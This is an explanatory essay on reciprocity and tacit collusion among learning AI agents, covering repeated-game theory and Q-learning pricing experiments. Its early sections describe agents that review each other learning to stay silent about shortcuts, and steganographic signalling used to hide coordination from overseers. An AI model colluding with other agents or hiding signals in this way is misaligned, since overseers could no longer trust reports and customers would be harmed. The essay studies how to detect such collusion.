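# Learned reciprocity among AI agents and the risk of unsanctioned coordination

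## Repeated games, reciprocity and unsanctioned coordination

Unsanctioned coordination among AI agents is joint behaviour that benefits the agents or their tasks at the expense of an overseer, a user or a third party who did not permit it. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents range from simple programs that set prices using a table of numbers to systems that use a large language model to write and run software. Much of the early evidence concerns prices. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Economists already had a theory for such an outcome, the theory of repeated games, which covers any parties who meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past conduct. Researchers have proposed that one AI agent should review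 another's work. Two agents that review each other also meet repeatedly and can return favours, which raises the question of whether they could learn to shield each other from checks.

### The parties, and the matter of permission

Each agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An overseer is a person or system responsible for checking what agents do. A third party is anyone outside the group of agents who is harmed by their coordination, such as a customer. The same person or organisation can have more than one of these roles. For example, a software company that deploys two coding agents is the principal of both, and also their overseer if its staff read the agents' reports on each other.

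Most cooperation between agents is welcome. When two of a company's coding agents divide up a project's files to avoid overwriting each other's work, they do what the company wants. If they approve each other's untested changes, they coordinate against the company and its customers. The two cases can look similar to an observer because in both, neither agent interferes with the other.

Definitions of collusion differ. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) defines it as an outcome in which agents earn more than they would at a Nash equilibrium and a third party fares worse than it would there. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this definition measures harm against a fixed baseline. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent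 AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion as undesired cooperation, which places more emphasis on whether the cooperation is permitted. The paper concedes that the boundary between useful and harmful cooperation depends on context.

Foxabbott and colleagues define collusion as agents acting to benefit jointly at a victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) objects that this definition presupposes intention and exact knowledge of each agent's incentives. A test based on who gained, who lost and what the rules allowed requires less, and an investigator can apply it without settling what, if anything, an agent intended.

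### An invented example: two agents that review each other

Suppose agents A and B review each other's work every round, and both take shortcuts. Each can report the other's shortcuts to the overseer or stay silent. The overseer rewards reports. The numbers below are made up for illustration, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B stays silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
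| A reports B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, an agent gets a higher payoff by reporting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the partner stays silent, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner reports. Mutual reporting is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, although both agents would get more from mutual silence. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it benefits the overseer because it leads the agents to report the shortcuts.

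In a repeated game, an agent also weighs future rewards. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next round's reward relative to this round's. A developer may set δ directly in training, and any chance that the two agents never meet again lowers it. Silence in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).

Take first a partner that stays silent until the other agent reports it and then reports in every later round. This is a trigger strategy, a rule under which a defection sets off a fixed response; the permanent version also goes by the name grim trigger. An agent that reports such a partner earns 5 now and 1 in each round afterwards, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that silence is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or

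δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-round gain from reporting, and the denominator is the gap between the tempting payoff and the punishment payoff. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) generalises this kind of argument. It shows that if players are patient enough, the threat of returning permanently to the one-round equilibrium can sustain any outcome they all prefer to it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, uses the same fraction with profits in place of the invented payoffs. There the threshold rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows, so a large cartel needs almost perfectly patient members.

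Tit-for-tat is milder than permanent retaliation. It begins with cooperation and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous through computer tournaments in which it beat more elaborate programs. It is the standard model of reciprocity, the practice of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Its mildness allows a second way to cheat. Suppose A reports once and then returns to tit-for-tat. In the next round, B copies A's report while A copies B's silence, and they swap roles every round after that. A earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), silence is at least as good only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. The threshold of 0.5 still applies to an agent that would report in every round, but the alternating pattern is more tempting and so sets the limit. At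 a discount factor of 0.6, permanent retaliation would keep the agents silent, but tit-for-tat would not.

Tit-for-tat has another weakness, which *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) demonstrates with the same alternating sequence. Two patient tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium is not subgame perfect, meaning that it does not hold after every possible history of play. In the example, with δ at 0.9, an agent whose partner has just reported it can retaliate and start the alternation, worth about 26.3, or let the report pass and return to mutual silence, worth 30. A calculating agent would let it pass, and a calculating partner would know that. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the requirement that punishing must be in the punishers' interest. Grim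 trigger meets it, because once both agents report, neither gains by stopping alone. Training may, however, have fixed a program's responses, in which case it may retaliate whether or not doing so is in its interest at that moment.

Punishment can also be both limited and credible. Suppose a report triggers a fixed number of rounds of mutual reporting, after which both agents return to silence. Each punishment round lowers the defector's payoff by 2, discounted, against an immediate gain of 2. One round cannot offset the gain, because δ is below 1. Two rounds suffice if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.62. Three rounds lower the threshold to about 0.54, close to the 0.5 required with permanent retaliation. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that any path of play that credible threats can sustain can also be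 sustained by a simple set of them, with one punishment for each player that is the same after every offence. If a player resists its punishment, the punishment starts again. In the price wars of the MIT chapter, firms flood the market until the price falls to zero, at a loss to themselves, because a firm that held back would restart the war and delay the return to high profits.

All of this assumes that each agent can see what the other did. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that observe the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a rival cheated or that demand is weak. Their firms start a price war of limited length whenever the price drops below a set level. These wars break out even when nobody has cheated, but without them each firm could cheat and blame the low price on weak demand.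 In the reviewing example, B may learn only that the overseer has rejected its work. If the overseer also checks the work itself, B cannot tell whether A reported it, and will sometimes retaliate against a partner that kept silent.

A known last round does even more damage to cooperation. No one can punish a report in that round, so both agents report. The threat of punishment is then empty in the round before, so they report there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt about the partner's payoffs can restore cooperation even when the last round is known. Their main result, a version of the folk theorem, is that if two players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that gives each more than it could secure on its own can arise in equilibrium. In the example, that includes lasting silence and many mixtures of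 silence and reporting. Because so many outcomes qualify, the theorem is of little help in forecasting. It shows which outcomes could last once agents reached them, but not whether agents would reach them.

### How a program could come to retaliate

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with good results become more likely. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, often by giving each action a probability. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what rewards they bring. Developers train language models in the same way, with a piece of text or a call to a software tool as the action.

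Such an agent does not start out knowing the thresholds derived above. A can learn that reporting brings punishment only by trying it and being punished, which requires that B's policy already retaliates. B is learning at the same time, from a partner that keeps changing. Retaliation also requires memory, because an agent that could not observe its partner's last move, directly or through its effects, could not respond differently to defection and cooperation. The agents that Sivachandran and Paleja analyse observe the joint actions of a fixed number of past rounds, and a policy counts as punishing if its action probabilities after a partner's defection differ from those after cooperation. Sivachandran and Paleja also assume that pricing agents which settle on collusion have in effect learned one of Abreu's punishment schemes. They describe this as a modelling assumption motivated by experiments,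 not a proven property.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so all the copies share any convention that one learns. High joint rewards in self-play are therefore weak evidence about how separately trained agents would behave together, as they would if two companies deployed their own systems. Experimenters can check with a stranger test, in which they switch learning off and pair agents that never trained together.

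### Three explanations for the same silence

Suppose an overseer finds that A and B have not reported each other in a thousand rounds. One explanation is enforcement by punishment, in which each agent stays silent because the other would respond to a report in a way that made it unprofitable. This mechanism, which is the one in the example, requires memory of past rounds, future rounds in which to punish, and a partner that reacts to being reported.

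The agents may instead respond separately to a shared incentive. If the payoffs changed so that the overseer gave no reward for reports and writing one took effort, silence might earn 3 against a silent partner and 0 against a reporting one, while reporting would earn 2 and −1. Each agent would then do best to stay silent whatever its partner did, at any discount factor, even if the two never met again. Shared habits or weaknesses from similar training can have the same effect without any incentive. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten language models reviewed code that the same set of models had written in earlier, finished runs, so no author could return the favour of a lenient review. Seven of the ten still accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The other three were strict, but they rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. An overseer who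 saw only that two lenient models had approved each other's code could easily mistake their poor judgement for an agreement.

The remaining possibility is explicit agreement, in which agents exchange messages that settle what each will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates open discussion of a joint strategy from steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals in word choice, in the topics they raise or in the size and timing of their bids. Both are forms of agreement because the agents communicate the plan through messages. Agreement and enforcement can also occur together. A cartel that cannot sue its members still has to deter them from cheating, and agents may likewise agree on a joint strategy through messages but keep to it because deviation is punished.

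Tacit collusion, the usual term for coordination without messages, covers both enforcement and independent responses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the term with a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets of two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. That rise is equally compatible with stations punishing price cuts and with algorithms that each settled on a high price and would have ignored a cut.

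### What would tell them apart

The most direct experiment is to force A to report for one round and record what B does next. If B carries on as before, nothing is enforcing A's silence. If B retaliates, the experimenter still has to check whether A ends up worse off than if it had stayed silent, which enforcement requires. With δ at 0.9, one round of mutual reporting followed by a return to silence would reduce A's later payoff by 1.8, less than the 2 it gained by reporting, so the response would look like punishment but leave the report profitable.

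Experimenters can also test whether silence depends on future punishment by retraining the agents with a discount factor of zero, hiding the partner's past moves, or assigning a new partner every round. Silence that rests on punishment should then break down, while silence that is profitable for each agent on its own should survive. Retraining matters because a policy that is no longer learning may keep its old behavior after the reason for it has gone. Another test is to give only agent A a large bonus for reporting. If the agents respond separately, A should change and B should not, but if punishment enforces their silence, B should begin to report as well.

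Some critics doubt that any such experiment carries over to real deployments. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, reports their view that agents may only be exploiting the equilibrium structure of the test game and have no general disposition to collude. The paper replies that simplified settings probably understate collusion. The critics' description could be accurate without being reassuring, because exploiting the equilibrium structure of a repeated game is what enforcing collusion consists of, and the third party is harmed either way. The objection does matter for whether the behaviour transfers to unfamiliar partners and new games, which only tests under those conditions can settle.

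The evidence for agreement is in the agents' messages. A plan logged before the behaviour is strong evidence, and Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode with the communication disturbed or partly removed to see whether the coordination persists. An empty log is weaker evidence against agreement, because agents might signal covertly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns developers that training agents not to discuss their strategy gives them a reason to coordinate in less visible ways.

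## The 2020 pricing experiment with Q-learning agents

High prices alone do not show that sellers punish each other. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak reported that learning programs held their output below the competitive level, which raises prices. Programs with no memory and no concern for future profit held it down even further, although such programs cannot deter each other by threatening punishment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues therefore examined the programs' strategies as well as their prices. They let two pricing agents compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled, then forced one to cut its price and recorded how the other responded.

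### The market and the temptation to undercut

Two firms each sell one product, and in every period they choose their prices at the same moment. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1).

This is a logit demand function, a standard formula for how customers divide among competing products. The quality index a is 2 for both products, and the 1 at the end of the denominator represents customers who buy neither. The parameter μ, here 0.25, measures how different the products are; as it approaches 0, they become perfect substitutes. Each unit costs c = 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1)q₁.

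With these parameters, the price in the single-period Nash equilibrium (the Nash price) is 1.473. Each firm then earns about 0.223, and 6 per cent of customers buy nothing. The monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, is 1.925. At that price each firm earns about 0.337, and 27 per cent of customers buy nothing. Customers are the third party in this market, and the higher price makes them pay more or go without.

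When both firms charge the monopoly price, each has a reason to undercut. The best cut for a single period is to about 1.66, which raises the undercutter's profit to about 0.412 and lowers its rival's to about 0.20. The fraction from the reviewing example gives the discount factor at which a permanent return to the Nash price would deter the cut:

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues put this threshold at about 40 per cent. They gave their agents a discount factor of 0.95, at which a much milder punishment is enough. The undercutter gains 0.074 in the period of the cut. If prices then fall to the Nash level for one period before returning to the monopoly level, it loses 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting. A single period of punishment would therefore deter the cut at this or any other discount factor above about 0.65. Punishment could sustain the monopoly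 price in this market, and the experiment tested whether the agents would learn to punish.

### How the agents learn

The agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each agent chooses among 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43, slightly below the Nash price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Its state, which is all it observes before choosing, is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and the table has an entry for each price in each state, or 3,375 entries in all. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then charging the price with the highest Q-value in every later period.

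After each period the agent revises only the entry that it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new state).

The learning rate α is 0.15, so each update keeps 85 per cent of the entry's old value. Suppose both agents have just charged 1.78, and one agent's table holds 6.00 for charging 1.78 again and 6.05 for cutting to 1.58. These Q-values are invented, but the profits follow from the demand formula. If both agents charge 1.78 again, each earns 0.322. If the best value in the new state is 6.20, the entry for charging 1.78 becomes 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.032.

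Cutting to 1.58 earns more immediately (0.353) but leads to a state in which the rival may respond with a low price. If the best value there is only 5.80, the entry for cutting becomes 0.85 × 6.05 + 0.15 × (0.353 + 0.95 × 5.80) = 6.022. The two updates switch the agent's preference from cutting its price to keeping it. The rule contains no term for the rival or for punishment, so retaliation affects the agent's choice only by lowering the value of the state that follows a cut.

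To explore, each agent picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β is 0.000004. This probability starts at 100 per cent and falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million. Through random choices alone, an agent visits each entry in its Q-table about 20 times on average.

A session stops once neither agent's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods if that never happens. Nearly all sessions settled before the limit. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, a single Q-learning agent finds the best policy in a stable environment, but there is no such guarantee for two agents that keep changing each other's environment. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters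 and checked afterwards whether each agent's final policy was a good response to the other's.

### Profits after learning

The paper measures collusion with an index called "profit gain", which is 0 per cent when firms earn the profit at the Nash price and 100 per cent when they earn the profit at the monopoly price. With the parameters above, the profit gain averaged 85 per cent, equivalent to a profit of about 0.32 per firm in each period. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, it ranged from 70 to 90 per cent.

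Once the two agents settled, they charged the same constant price in 28 per cent of sessions and different constant prices in another 37 per cent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually repeating every two periods.

In 50.5 per cent of sessions the final policies formed a Nash equilibrium. The profit gain in those sessions was also about 85 per cent, so high profits did not depend on an agent missing a better response. Across all sessions, the agents gave up an average of only 0.2 per cent of their attainable discounted profit. However, the policies were almost never subgame perfect, because the agents' choices were often slightly worse than the best available in states that ordinary play did not reach.

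Calvano and colleagues also trained agents under conditions in which punishment cannot work. Agents without memory reached a profit gain only slightly above the 12 per cent or so that the price grid could produce by itself. The grid does not include the exact Nash price, and the next price up yields that gain. When agents had memory but gave the future less weight, the profit gain fell smoothly, reaching 16 per cent at a discount factor of 0.35. Contrary to the theory, it then rose a little as the discount factor fell further. Calvano and colleagues suspect a side effect of the update rule, in which a lower discount factor gives new information more weight and can disrupt learning while the agents explore widely.

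### The forced price cut

In the forced-deviation test, the experimenters overrode one agent's choice for a single period in each trained pair, then let both agents follow their learned policies again. The table shows the average outcome of a forced cut to 1.58 for pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78, the most common shared price. The profits follow from the demand formula.

| Period | Price of the agent forced to cut | Rival's price | Profit of the agent forced to cut |
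|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1.58 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.353 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
| 3 onwards | gradual rise to the old level | gradual rise to the old level | gradual recovery |

The rival could not react in period 1 because both agents set prices simultaneously. In period 2 it lowered its price by about 13 per cent. The agent that had cut its price gained about 0.03 in the first period but lost about 0.07 in the second. The punishment usually ended after five to seven periods. Overall, the forced cut lowered that agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent. Enforcement requires such cuts to be unprofitable, and the rival's response made them so in more than 95 per cent of cases across all starting prices.

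The size of the cut made little difference to the response. After a deep cut to 1.43, the agent that had cut raised its price to about 1.56 in period 2, close to its rival's. After a shallow cut to 1.74, it lowered its price further, to about 1.55, and the rival again went down to about 1.54. Calvano and colleagues consider this overshooting important because a system that merely drifted back to its resting point after a disturbance would be unlikely to move further away first. They also point out that the agent lowers its price in period 2 before the rival has retaliated, which suggests its policy already takes the retaliation into account.

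Agents that remember only one period can carry out a punishment lasting several periods because each pair of low prices is a state. The agents respond to that state with somewhat higher prices, which form the next state, and so on until prices are back at the old level. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 states, including those in which both agents had cut their prices.

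No session produced a grim trigger. According to the authors, random exploration would soon have set off the permanent punishment and trapped both agents in it. The punishments the agents learned look more like the temporary ones in Abreu's theory, but milder, since prices stayed well above the Nash price and rose gradually instead of jumping back. Across the combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, harsher retaliation was associated with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

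### More firms, unequal costs and uncertain demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed one feature of the market at a time and trained new agents.

| Change to the basic market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 76% |
| One firm's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Random demand shocks of up to 0.15 | 80% |
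| Random demand shocks of up to 0.25 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

The profit gain fell as firms were added, as theory predicts, but part of the fall occurred because the agents learned less well. With three firms the table grows from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, and with four to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the experimenters let three agents explore more, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 per cent. Punishments among three or four firms also tended to be longer and harsher.

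The agents colluded tacitly even when the firms had unequal costs, which might seem to make collusion difficult because the firms have to settle both how high prices should be and how to share the profit. The less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of the gain. That division lowers joint profit, which is highest when the lower-cost firm makes more of the sales.

The demand shocks changed how attractive it was to buy neither product, and the agents could not see a shock before choosing their prices. They handled these shocks better than they handled a competitor that entered and left the market. With that competitor, fewer than 10 per cent of sessions ended in equilibrium, punishments were mild, and a sizeable share of price cuts paid off. Profits still stayed well above the Nash level, even though enforcement often failed.

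### New partners

Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods or more. If a period lasted a few minutes, that would be several years of trading, although profits began to rise long before the agents' behaviour settled. A firm could avoid the wait by training its agent in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds of computing time, but the trained agent would then face a rival it had never encountered.

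To test whether coordination would carry over to new partners, Calvano and colleagues re-paired the trained agents. They switched exploration off but let the agents keep updating their tables. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the researchers conclude that coordination is "almost completely" specific to the pair. The profit gain then rose again, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original learning time, at a level somewhat below the old one. Turning exploration back on restored the original level.

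The agents kept learning, so this was not a stranger test, which requires learning to be off. Only the initial fall indicates how the trained policies perform together before they adapt. Even then, the agents were strangers only in a limited sense, because they had all learned with the same method in the same market.

### Taking turns, hidden output and fluctuating costs

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices. Each responded only to its rival's current price. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller took the whole market. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of those reached the highest possible joint profit. In these 241 runs, Klein forced one agent to cut its price. Prices spiralled downwards, the agent that had cut its price ended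 up with a net loss, and after several periods prices jumped back to the monopoly level. The jumps came at different times in different runs, so the return looks gradual when the runs are averaged.

With a finer grid of 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. The agents undercut each other step by step until one of them raised its price sharply, and then the decline began again. The same agent bore the cost of the increase each time, and its rival benefited. Average profits stayed above the competitive level in these cycles too, but one agent could have done better with a different policy.

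*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the four economists who ran the 2020 experiment, uses a version of Green and Porter's model. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the last market price, while demand varies at random between two levels. The profit gain was 76 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the agents could see each other's output in the same uncertain market. With larger swings in demand, the figures were 72 and 84 per cent.

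On average, the agents responded to a fall in price, whatever its cause, by producing more and then gradually cutting back. A bad demand shock could therefore start a price war between two agents that had both kept their output low, as in Green and Porter's theory. When Calzolari and colleagues matched their agents with new partners, the profit gain fell from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent, a smaller drop than in the original experiment, and recovered to more than 60 per cent within a few thousand periods.

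Gonzalo Ballestero's *Algorithmic collusion under sequential pricing and stochastic costs* (2026) adds fluctuating costs to a market in which firms take turns setting prices, and finds a similar pattern of high profits.

### The authors' interpretation

Calvano and colleagues conclude that their agents learned genuine tacit collusion, a reading that later work such as *Artificial Collusion* disputes. They count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. They find such a scheme in the retaliation and gradual return to higher prices that followed the forced price cuts. The agents learned this scheme by trial and error, without messages or instructions to collude.

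That matters because competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and there is no trace of one here. The paper also suggests a new opportunity for enforcement, since an authority could obtain a suspect pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which it cannot do with a human manager. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative. The questions it leaves open include whether different kinds of algorithm could coordinate, whether faster learners would behave the same way, and what would happen if one firm's costs changed without its rival knowing. In that last case, the rival could not easily tell whether a price cut was a defection or a response to lower costs.

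## Whether the pricing agents really punish

In the 2020 experiment, a forced price cut led to several periods of low prices and then a recovery. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence that the agents punish price cuts. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested that interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same simulated market, then switched learning off and examined the finished policies. Prices were high again, with the pairs averaging 0.668 on a price-based collusion index. A forced price cut also produced the same pattern as in 2020. When the researchers made one agent undercut its rival for one period, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from about 1.78. In 1,006 pairs, both prices then returned to their old pattern, after 4.7 periods on average.

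Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that their agents did not learn a punishment scheme in Friedman's and Abreu's sense, meaning one that makes it unprofitable to depart from a set path of play. Some of their tests support that conclusion only weakly, because a real punishment rule could produce the same result, but their calculation of incentives is much harder to rebut.

### Price rises, scripted punishers and a single destination

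An agent that punishes defection should not retaliate when its rival raises its price, since the rise sends it customers. Yet when the researchers forced one agent up to the monopoly price for a period, the other cut its price to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed price wars after price rises. They add that agents can settle on outcomes worse for them than the Nash outcome and penalise departures from those outcomes too.

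Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can occur in equilibrium. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, make the same point in defence of their agents, noting that a grim trigger also reacts to any departure from the agreed price, upward or downward. They nevertheless find it puzzling that agents learned this by trial and error. The result shows that the agents do not respond only to defections, but it does not show whether the response deters defections.

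The researchers next paired each of the 2,048 trained agents with a scripted grim trigger. Play began at the cooperative price, so the agent would face permanent punishment only if it undercut. Within four periods 1,577 agents (77 per cent) did so, and they never returned to cooperation. An agent with a general rule for avoiding price wars would have kept its price up. But a trained agent observes only the last period's prices, and until it cuts, a grim trigger looks like any other seller at the same price. Learning was also turned off, so the agent could not discover what a cut would cost. The test shows that the agents lack a general rule, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a familiar partner.

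Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each agent's response to its rival's last price with the most profitable single-period reply, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.18. This is weak evidence against punishment, because a punishment rule need not follow the most profitable single-period reply. A grim trigger, for example, sets the same price after a small cut as after a large one.

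The researchers give most weight to a test of where prices end up. With learning off, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices always leads to the same next pair, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs of agents (89 per cent), every starting point led to the same repeating pattern, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance, whatever caused it. Calvano and colleagues reported a similar figure, 92 per cent, in 2020. For comparison, the researchers tested untrained pairs, whose tables they filled with random values. These pairs returned to their earlier prices after 70 per cent of forced deviations, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs, and took about 14 periods to do so rather than 5. Training made recovery faster and more reliable, but because untrained pairs usually recovered too, recovery alone is poor evidence of forgiveness.

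It is not evidence against punishment either. Suppose two sellers can each charge only a high or a low price, and both follow a rule called win-stay lose-shift. Each charges the high price if both charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. They reach the high price from every starting point, yet *Artificial Collusion* shows that their strategies form an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learning agents in a simplified market learned this rule.

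A table with a single period of memory can hold a punishment rule, so the table's limits do not explain why trained agents lack a clear one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand into tables of the same size, and both worked as intended. One charges the Nash price for as long as the rival undercuts. The other punishes permanently after the rival undercuts, using its own last price to record that punishment has begun.

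### Partners that never trained together

*Artificial Collusion* gives another reason firms would have to train these agents in simulation and then deploy them against unfamiliar rivals. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 per cent of the discounted total, so profits that appear only after learning on live customers would be worth almost nothing.

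Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly paired agents with new partners 2,000 times, with learning off. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices averaged below the Nash level in 7.4 per cent of pairings. The index was no better, at 0.138, when both agents had settled on the same price with their original partners. They conclude that the high price is a convention between the original partners, not a strategy that either agent uses with other partners.

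In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) turned learning off and matched agents with partners they had not trained with, using a grid of 20 prices. Profits fell to the Nash level on average and stayed there however long the agents played. When the new partner also had different costs, an index based on profits fell by 72 per cent on average. The researchers attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which a policy fits its training too closely to work elsewhere. Two pairs had settled on the same high price but responded differently to other prices. When the researchers matched an agent from one pair with an agent from the other, prices drifted into patterns that neither pair had settled on. High profits returned once learning was back on, as in the 2020 rematching, but only after a long time.

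Overfitting does not rule out punishment, because many different punishment strategies can support the same high price, and two agents with incompatible strategies could keep setting off each other's price wars. The stranger test does show that neither agent's learned coordination carries over to a new partner.

In some markets, Eschenbaum and colleagues also made high prices survive a change of partner by letting each agent observe its own last price but not its rival's. Once learning stops, such an agent's prices do not depend on what its rival does, so it cannot punish anyone. Punishment therefore could not have supported the high prices that transferred best. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that regulators should watch for firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, since similar restrictions on both sides could make collusion robust.

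### A cut that loses and a plan that pays

Forcing a firm to cut its price can seem to show that defection is punished, even when the other firm can defect unpunished. *Artificial Collusion* gives an example with two prices. Both firms charge the high price except after a period in which firm 1 alone charged the low one. If an experimenter forces firm 1 to cut, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Firm 1 loses by the cut if its discount factor is above about 0.27. But firm 2 can charge the low price forever while firm 1 stays high, and earn about 9 per cent more than it would by cooperating. The strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, although the test on firm 1 gives the same result as it would if each firm punished the other's cuts.

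*Artificial Collusion* could check every possible strategy because there were only two prices. With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided checking them all by taking each trained partner's policy as given and calculating the best reply to it.

The first test used the same deviation as Calvano and colleagues, a one-period undercut. In 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 per cent), it lowered the discounted profit of the agent that made it. On average, that agent gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards. In most pairs, then, the response made this deviation unprofitable, as enforcement requires.

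That calculation assumes that the agent goes back to its learned policy immediately after the cut. A firm trying to exploit its rival could instead cut again, hold its price down or raise it, depending on how the rival responds. Because the rival's policy is fixed, dynamic programming, a standard method for finding the best sequence of choices, can find the firm's best plan exactly for all 225 states. The best plan increased discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following a best plan, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

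The two results are compatible because the agent's own policy causes part of the loss after a single cut. That policy may choose badly in the unfamiliar states that follow, and the best plan replaces those choices. The demand formula implies that the best reply to a rival that always charged 1.78 would earn about 0.355 per period, only 10 per cent more than the 0.322 from matching its price. The average gain is larger, which suggests that the best plans also exploit the rival's responses, for example by leading it to a higher price and then undercutting it.

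This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that about half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier procedure as checking only single changes from states that ordinary play reaches, and suggest that a longer series of changes could still be profitable. Their reading does not fully resolve the conflict, because in a Nash equilibrium no series of changes is profitable, whatever its length.

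Some of the difference may come from training. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million steps, restarting from random prices every 10,000, whereas the original agents trained until their preferred prices stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-period cut lost money in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4 per cent on average. Longer training reduced the opportunity for gain but did not remove it. Five pairs are too few to show how often fully trained agents reach an equilibrium.

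### Why the agents leave the profit untaken

As exploration declines, the two agents visit a narrower range of states around their usual prices. They stop updating their table entries for other states, so those entries keep their starting values or reflect a few visits made when the partner behaved differently.

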